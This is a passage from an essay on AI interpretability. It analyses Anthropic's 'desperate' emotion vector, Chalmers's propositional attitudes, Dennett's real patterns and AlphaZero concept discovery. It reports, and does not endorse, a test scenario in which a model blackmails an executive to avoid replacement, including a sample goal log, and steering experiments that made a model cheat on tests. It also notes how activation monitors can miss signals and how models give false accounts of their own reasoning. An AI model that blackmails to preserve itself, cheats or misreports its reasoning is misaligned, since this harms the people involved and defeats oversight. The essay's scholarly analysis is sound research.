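The difference matters because Anthropic suggests monitoring emotion vectors as an early warning of bad behaviour. If the activations are (0, 5), the reading for "desperate" is 0, but the activity along $s$ is 4. A monitor would detect nothing, although the later layers were receiving a strong signal.

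The Tylenol test can't show whether a vector represents an emotion or a situation, since a larger dose makes the situation more dangerous and fear more appropriate at the same time. A better test would separate the two by comparing a story about a serene monk who has seven minutes to live and no way out with a story about a student who is frantic over a minor essay but has weeks to finish it. A vector for an emotion should be more active on the student's story, and a vector for a situation should be more active on the monk's.

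The distinction may be less sharp than this, since being desperate partly consists of recognising that few options are left and becoming willing to do drastic things. A representation of being trapped that made the model more willing to do drastic things would then be close to a functional emotion. This reading seems reasonable, but it makes "desperate" a looser description of the vector.

The choice of 171 emotion words also limits what the method can find. It will give a reading for each emotion on any text, even if the model divides its states differently. A state that affects the model's conduct but has no name will show up only as a mixture of named states. Resemblances to human psychology are therefore less surprising than if the researchers had found the directions first and named them afterwards. The steering results are better evidence, because the choice of words didn't determine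 what the model would do.

### The actor and the part

Anthropic largely accepts that the model is only playing a part, and that any desperation therefore belongs to Alex and not to Claude. It compares the model to a method actor, who has to understand a character's thoughts and feelings to portray him well. The first stage of training teaches the model to predict human writing, which requires some grasp of how angry or guilty people behave. Later training teaches it to play an assistant. Developers can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people.

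Anthropic's answer to the objection is that the part a model plays affects its behaviour. An actor who believes that his character is frightened plays the scene differently, and if he has access to a company's email, he actually sends the threats his character makes. The character's emotions can also explain the performance even if the actor doesn't share them, and may explain it better than the actor's biography does.

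But role-play does change what the behaviour depends on. If the model blackmails because it expects a desperate Alex to do so, then giving Alex a different character should change the behaviour under the same pressure. The researchers could test this by describing Alex as someone who becomes scrupulous when frightened, and then steering with the "desperate" vector. If the rate of blackmail fell, the vector would be acting through the model's picture of the character, whereas if it rose as before, the effect would be more like a general push towards drastic behaviour.

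Stanford's Luo Lab calls it debatable whether a language model's emotional computations can teach us about those in brains. It still thinks researchers can learn a lot from analysing a system in which they can inspect every part.

### Beliefs and goals

Knowing that someone was desperate doesn't tell us what he was trying to achieve. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that to understand an AI system we need its *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing that something is so, wanting it to be so, or giving it a certain probability. (A *credence* is a degree of belief, so someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain thinks there is a one in four chance of it.)

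Knowing which concepts are active in a model is not enough to explain its behaviour. If "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. We also need to know the model's attitude to the complete proposition, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. The "desperate" vector illustrates both gaps. It was active both when the model read the executive's plea and when it wrote as Alex, so we can't tell from a high reading who is desperate, or about what.

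Chalmers proposes *thought logging*, which would list a system's most important attitudes as they change. His example is a few lines about a chess move. A similar log for the blackmail case might read:

- Goal: I am not replaced.
- Judgement, with credence 0.8: if I threaten to reveal the affair, the executive will cancel the replacement.
- Goal: I threaten to reveal the affair.

This explanation pairs a desire with a belief, as Davidson's primary reasons do. It also makes predictions that "desperate" doesn't. If the executive's wife already knew about the affair, the credence should fall and the threat should disappear. Desperation might explain why the first goal outweighed the model's usual reluctance to threaten people, but the explanation still needs the goal and the belief.

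To write such a log, researchers would need a theory of what makes an internal state a belief or goal *about* something. Chalmers calls the study of this question *psychosemantics* and says that most theories in it rely on information, use or both. These are also the first two of Harding's conditions for representation. Theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and theories based on use often leave several interpretations open, so many theorists now combine the two. The "desperate" vector meets both conditions fairly well, but that makes it at most a representation of desperation, and someone can have the concept of desperation, and even act on it, without being desperate.

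Researchers have made some progress with beliefs. Chalmers describes a network trained on the board game Othello, in which researchers could use probes on the activations to determine whether a given square held a black or a white piece. When they changed the activations to switch a piece from black to white, the network's moves suited the altered board. Researchers also edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it didn't name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called", so the edit had changed something less general than a human belief. None of these methods obviously extends to goals, which an explanation of blackmail needs most.

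Critics might object that AI systems have no minds and so have no beliefs or desires. Chalmers suggests using broader notions that don't require a mind, as when we say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70. Critics might also object that an AI's psychology may be so unlike ours that human principles mislead us. Chalmers agrees that many of these principles may not carry over, but thinks one must: a system that wants something will tend to do what it believes will bring it about, because that is part of what wanting and believing are. This answers the second objection for the log above but not for the word "desperate", since no comparable principle connects desperation with blackmail.

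Chalmers also considers whether we could drop attitudes and explain everything by the algorithm. He accepts that an algorithmic account will often predict better, but he thinks that people would struggle to follow it, that it would miss generalisations, and that it wouldn't tell us why the system acted as it did. Only the objection about generalisations is clearly about explanation, in the sense of what the behaviour depends on. The first objection is about intelligibility, and the third assumes that explaining why the system acted means giving its reason.

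### Patterns worth betting on

Daniel Dennett's account of belief does not require us to find beliefs inside a system. We take what he calls the *intentional stance* towards something when we predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If the predictions are good enough, he holds, the beliefs and desires are real in the sense that a pattern is real.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains this sense with pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. But if a picture shows black bars with 9 dots out of place, we can describe the bars briefly and give the position of each misplaced dot in about 10 bits, for a total far below 900. The bars are a real pattern, even with the exceptions, because this description is shorter than the full list.

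His larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. An observer could predict its next move by calculating the state of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out the best move for white. The second method is riskier, because the program may play badly, but it takes far less work.

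By this standard, "the model is getting desperate" may well describe a real pattern, since it compresses a vast number of activations into a few words and helps us predict what will happen next. But the standard is lenient. Dennett imagines two people who see different patterns in the same data, allow for different error rates, and both get rich by betting on them. He sees no need to decide which of them is right. Someone betting on "desperate" and someone betting on "out of options" could both profit in this way. The standard doesn't tell us which description to use when their predictions differ, as they would about the monk.

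Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter test, which he calls the *unity condition*. We should use mental terms only if they group episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, we have no reason to say it wants food, because the chemical explains every case. If an animal gets food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, the cases may have nothing in common except that the animal does what is likely to get it food.

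The "desperate" vector seems to meet this condition. It becomes active on a pleading email, a deadline, a series of failed tests and a shrinking token budget, and steering with it leads to both threats and cheating. No single phrase or type of output covers all of these. However, Bennett assumed that no mechanical description would unify an animal's food-seeking, whereas these cases share a measurable direction, so "direction 88 was active" unifies them too. But to predict which new situations will activate that direction before running the model on them, we need a description of the situations. Both "desperate" and "out of options" are such descriptions, so Bennett's test supports using one without showing that it should be emotional.

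### What the person affected needs to know

Citing a direction in activation space would not help the executive who receives the threat understand why the model made it. Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that people affected by an automated decision can often judge whether it was justified from an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals, as long as the explanation is brief and reliably predicts the system's behaviour. We accept such explanations from judges and councils without examining their brains. He sees no reason to hold machines that do the same job to a different standard, unless something about a particular system calls for it.

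One of his examples is a network that has learned to rate prisoners as being at high risk of reoffending if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 for seriousness. If we treat this rule as the network's belief, we can predict that it will rate an 18-year-old whose offence scores 7 as low-risk. If the belief were instead about prisoners' ethnic background, a prisoner would have grounds for a legal challenge without having to examine the network's weights.

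Zerilli doesn't think prediction is enough, because one could simulate an agent perfectly and still not understand why it acts as it does. He also wants the explanation to be meaningful to the person receiving it. This makes the explanation more intelligible, but doesn't guarantee that it identifies what the decision depended on. He discusses a risk model that uses age and criminal history, both correlated with race, but not race itself. He says an explanation that cited race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores. A prisoner who relied on it would wrongly think that changing only his race would change his score, and he might challenge the wrong part of the system.

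Zerilli's argument also depends on taking a network's good faith for granted, which he thinks we can do because such systems are too unsophisticated to have deceptive motives. That assumption suits simple classifiers better than chatbots. A classifier that scores prisoners doesn't write its own justification, but a language model can, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was false without any motive to deceive. When steering with "desperate" made Sonnet 4.5 cheat in composed and methodical prose, the prose gave no sign of what had changed its behaviour.

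Zerilli allows that engineers need deeper explanations to repair a malfunction or improve a system. In the blackmail case, "It was trying to avoid being replaced, and it had found out about the affair" is enough for the executive to judge the threat, if that explanation is true. Adding "it was desperate" might make him more forgiving, as it would with a person, but nothing in the experiments supports that reaction. The engineer needs to know what to change so that it doesn't happen again, so "desperate" is useful to her only as far as it correctly predicts which changes will work.

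## Concepts people lacked: AlphaZero's chess ideas and invented words

Anthropic's researchers looked only for emotions that already have names. A network may also rely on concepts that nobody has named or thought of. Chess is a good place to look for such concepts because people have studied it for centuries and the best programs have long been stronger than any human.

One such program, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, taught itself chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers can nevertheless recover many human chess concepts from its activations.

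Deeper layers of a chess network may contain other concepts that people lack. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength, did so with only 50% to 65% accuracy. They describe the deeper representations as alien. But accuracy could also fall because those layers have dropped information they no longer need, and the fall doesn't show what they contain instead.

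In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract new concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to some of the world's best chess players. *PNAS* published the study in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

### Finding a direction that has no name

AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and some worse lines. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept is a direction in activation space, and that the preferred line often contains more of the concept than a worse line does. They then looked for a direction v that satisfies

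$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T,$$

where $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations at step t of the preferred line and the worse one. Keeping $\|v\|_1$, the total size of v's entries, small favours directions that involve few neurons. (The left side has to exceed the right by some margin, because otherwise a list of zeros would satisfy every condition.) If AlphaZero chose the line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

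Suppose a layer has three neurons. At the first step their activations are (2, 1, 3) in the preferred line and (1, 1, 3) in the worse one, and at the second step they are (3, 0, 2) and (1, 2, 4). The direction (1, 0, 0) satisfies both conditions, because the first neuron is more active in the preferred line both times. Many directions would satisfy so few conditions, so Schut and colleagues also compared the preferred line with other worse ones, which branch off from it at later moves.

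They searched positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates playing strength, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the other. The difference between them is probably something AlphaZero learned late in training.

### Two filters

Some of the resulting directions represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues kept only those they could teach to another network. For each direction, they collected *prototypes*, positions where AlphaZero's preferred line satisfies the same conditions. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to copy the finished version's choices on some prototypes and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidate directions.

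They also trained pupils on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These pupils learned less than those trained on prototypes, even when the test used random positions. So pupils learned something about good play in general from the prototypes, in addition to any particular concept.

The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each direction from patterns in AlphaZero's activations, once using AlphaZero's own games and once using games between grandmasters. They kept a direction if AlphaZero's games gave the better fit however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving 17 or 18 of every original 1,000. A direction that passes is poorly represented in grandmasters' games, but some player may still have had the idea.

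Neither filter tests whether changing the activations along a direction would change AlphaZero's moves. A direction could pass both filters and still only correlate with the moves without affecting them, as unit A did with the output of the three-digit network.

### Four grandmasters

Four players took part, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. They first looked for the best move in four positions per concept, then studied those positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new positions for the same concepts. The researchers never named the concepts. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

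| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **Total** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.3 by the usual formula. Even at that minimum, the true gain could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles per concept.

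A more serious problem is that the study describes no control group of players. Someone who has just seen a dozen surprising solutions may start looking for surprising moves, whatever concept the puzzles share. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it less likely with players who routinely look for non-obvious ideas. That is a fair point about world champions, but the pupil networks also improved on positions unrelated to the concept. A second group of players, given equally strange positions chosen at random, would have shown how much of the gain was specific to the concept.

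### What the players learned

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. This leaves Black's king more exposed. A few moves later, White can therefore give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, and still have the better position. White would be losing if the pawn were not on h6.

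This is a good explanation of why the move works. It identifies, in ordinary chess language, what White's advantage depends on and what would happen otherwise. But it covers only one position. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a pawn sacrifice close to White's king, and Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. They suggest that the concept is to use tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, but that would also describe many ordinary games.

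The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. The player may have grasped something that the description misses, or may just have become more willing to consider odd moves.

### New words for models and people

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think missing words are a general obstacle to interpretability. Their premise is that people and models divide up the world differently. If researchers call a neuron that tracks whether a text is positive or negative a "sentiment neuron", they will tend to assume that it matches the human concept. A new word, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", would remind them that they still have to find out what it covers. Numbering the neuron would do that too, but people can use a word in sentences, for example to ask for an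 answer that is good in the model's sense, but short.

One objection is that our existing words can already describe any concept at enough length. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but say it would be cumbersome. Without the word "house", we would have to describe one every time, and we couldn't form "houseboat". This is a good argument for new words, but it weakens the claim in the paper's title, because it implies that we could understand AI in our existing vocabulary, only less conveniently.

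Another objection is that models' concepts will converge on ours as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the concepts of superhuman systems will probably move further from ours, since these systems can do things we don't know how to do. AlphaZero offers some support to both views, because it rediscovered many human concepts and also seems to have learned some that people lacked.

To train a new word, they use the fact that a language model first converts each word into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. They add a word w with its own embedding $E_w$ and write prompts x that contain it. Each prompt comes with a response they want, $y_c$, and one they don't, $y_r$. Training then adjusts only the new embedding:

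$$\min_{E_w} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\right].$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the wanted response becomes more likely relative to the other. The rest of the model stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word.

Hewitt and colleagues tried this on Gemma, a family of open models from Google, with three words:

- The first controls length. When they asked for answers of, say, 600 to 1,000 words, Gemma never complied on the test questions. Replacing "ensure" in the request with the new word made it comply much more often.
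- The second controls variety. Asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a number chosen at random. With the new word, its guesses varied much more.
- The third stands for what Gemma itself considers a good response. They had Gemma score its own answers, then trained the word on its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Requests for "extremely good" answers in this sense produced answers that Gemma scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones.

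Only the third word stands for one of the model's concepts. The word helped the researchers produce examples, but they had to read the answers to find out what it meant, and they described what they saw in ordinary English. When asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma was effusive if the answer was supposed to be good and refused if it was supposed not to be.

### Asking a model to define the word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for a version of Gemma, one for each of seven kinds of answer, including very short, flattering and wrong ones. They gave Gemma no descriptions of the words, but when asked what a word meant, it could often produce one. For the "wrong" kind, it wrote that the answers lacked complete, coherent or meaningful content.

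A definition like this might be only a plausible guess, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition was. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues replaced the word in the prompt with the definition and checked whether the answers changed in the same way. They call this *plug-in evaluation*. In the table, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the examples used to train the word.

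| Kind of answer | New word | Long definition | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Uses "like" a lot | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long definitions scored well, but a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote them from Gemma's replies to a questionnaire. The definition of "wrong" also shows how little a high score can establish. It is an instruction to give random words, meaningless strings or misspelt fragments. Such answers are wrong, but a reader of that definition would not expect a fluent answer that gets the facts wrong.

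In an earlier, informal experiment, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same request cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a *machine-only synonym*, because it has the intended effect on models but doesn't seem to have the corresponding meaning for people.

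Some of the other synonyms may partly reflect where training began, because each new embedding started as a copy of an existing word's. For short answers, that word was "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". For flattery, it was "single", and the synonyms included "unrivaled" and "unique".

Even so, a word's effect did not depend on how apt it seemed. "Identical" is a baffling synonym for "short", but it moved Gemma's answers 57% of the way to the short ones in the training examples. "Lengthy", a perfect synonym for "long", moved them only 13% of the way to the long ones.

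Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for responses to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. People can't easily judge this by reading. Gemma produced these high-probability responses 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when given five examples instead. Part of what it learned was probably brevity, since the word for short answers produced high-probability responses 72% of the time. But it also learned something else, because when the researchers asked for high-probability responses that also contained more numbers, 24% had high probability although only 4% were short. A user could get the responses she wanted with this word without knowing what features they share.

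### The model as a teacher

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that models should do the teaching themselves. In *agentic interpretability*, a language model keeps track of what a person knows and misunderstands over a long conversation, and uses this to help them understand the model. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. If it discovered that a player understood sacrifices but struggled with complex positional play, it would introduce a term such as "super_chess_37", set puzzles at the edge of the player's ability and answer questions.

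To check whether the lessons worked, researchers would show the player new positions, ask whether the concept applied, and compare the player's answers with the model's. This is a better test than asking whether the player found the lessons clear, but so far the tutor is only a thought experiment.

Kim and colleagues admit that the approach may sacrifice completeness for interaction. Important behaviour can go unnoticed in a conversation, especially if the model is deceptive, so they think inspecting a network directly may be better for high-stakes safety work. Conversations are also hard to repeat, because each depends on the person taking part.

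Even an honest tutor could mislead people, because models have little insight into why they behave as they do, as Kim and colleagues accept. A tutor that keeps adjusting its account until the student finds it clear may settle on something like Haiku's story about carrying the 1. One of their suggestions would help, which is to remove or amplify parts of the model while questioning it, and compare what it says with what the changes do.

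### Learning a concept or gaining a skill

If the grandmasters did learn AlphaZero's concepts, then people can acquire a network's concepts while studying it and don't need to have them beforehand. The players had no word for the ideas and no teacher who could state them, but they found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying examples, much as children learn many words without definitions.

The players already shared a great deal with AlphaZero, including the rules, the aim of winning and familiar ideas such as space and weakness. This fits Davidson's view that we can make sense of a difference in concepts only against a background of agreement. But Schut and colleagues found their directions before they had the concepts, which they are still looking for. This fits less well with a strict reading of Winch, on which an investigator must have the relevant concepts before she can form hypotheses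 about causes.

We can't tell how far this extends, because the players saw only concepts that had passed a test of teachability, in a game with fixed rules and a clear result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that people can understand everything important to a model's behaviour would also have to hold for concepts that failed the test and for other kinds of task.

The other possibility is that the players gained a skill without an explanation. The researchers did not test whether the players could say what a set of puzzles had in common, and could themselves say so only roughly. People have many such skills. Kim and colleagues mention native speakers, who speak fluently but struggle to teach the rules. De Regt connects understanding with the skill of seeing what follows without exact calculation, which a grandmaster may well have. But he also requires an explanation, and a player who merely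 senses that the bishop belongs on g5 can't give one.

A player who can say why the bishop move is good has explained something about chess, but not necessarily why AlphaZero chose it. The weakness at h6 justifies the move but may not have led AlphaZero to choose it, just as the man who wanted to lose weight may have gone to the gym for the company. Researchers could test this by altering the position so that a pawn on h6 no longer exposes Black's king, and seeing whether AlphaZero still puts the bishop on g5. They could also suppress the concept's direction in the original position and see whether the move changes.

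Altered positions would also help to test the players. A player who had only learned to expect surprising moves would probably keep choosing them where they no longer work. If she had learned the concept, she would stop choosing them in the same positions where AlphaZero stops. She would then know what AlphaZero's choice depends on well enough to predict it, but if she couldn't put this into words, she could pass it on only by showing someone else the puzzles.
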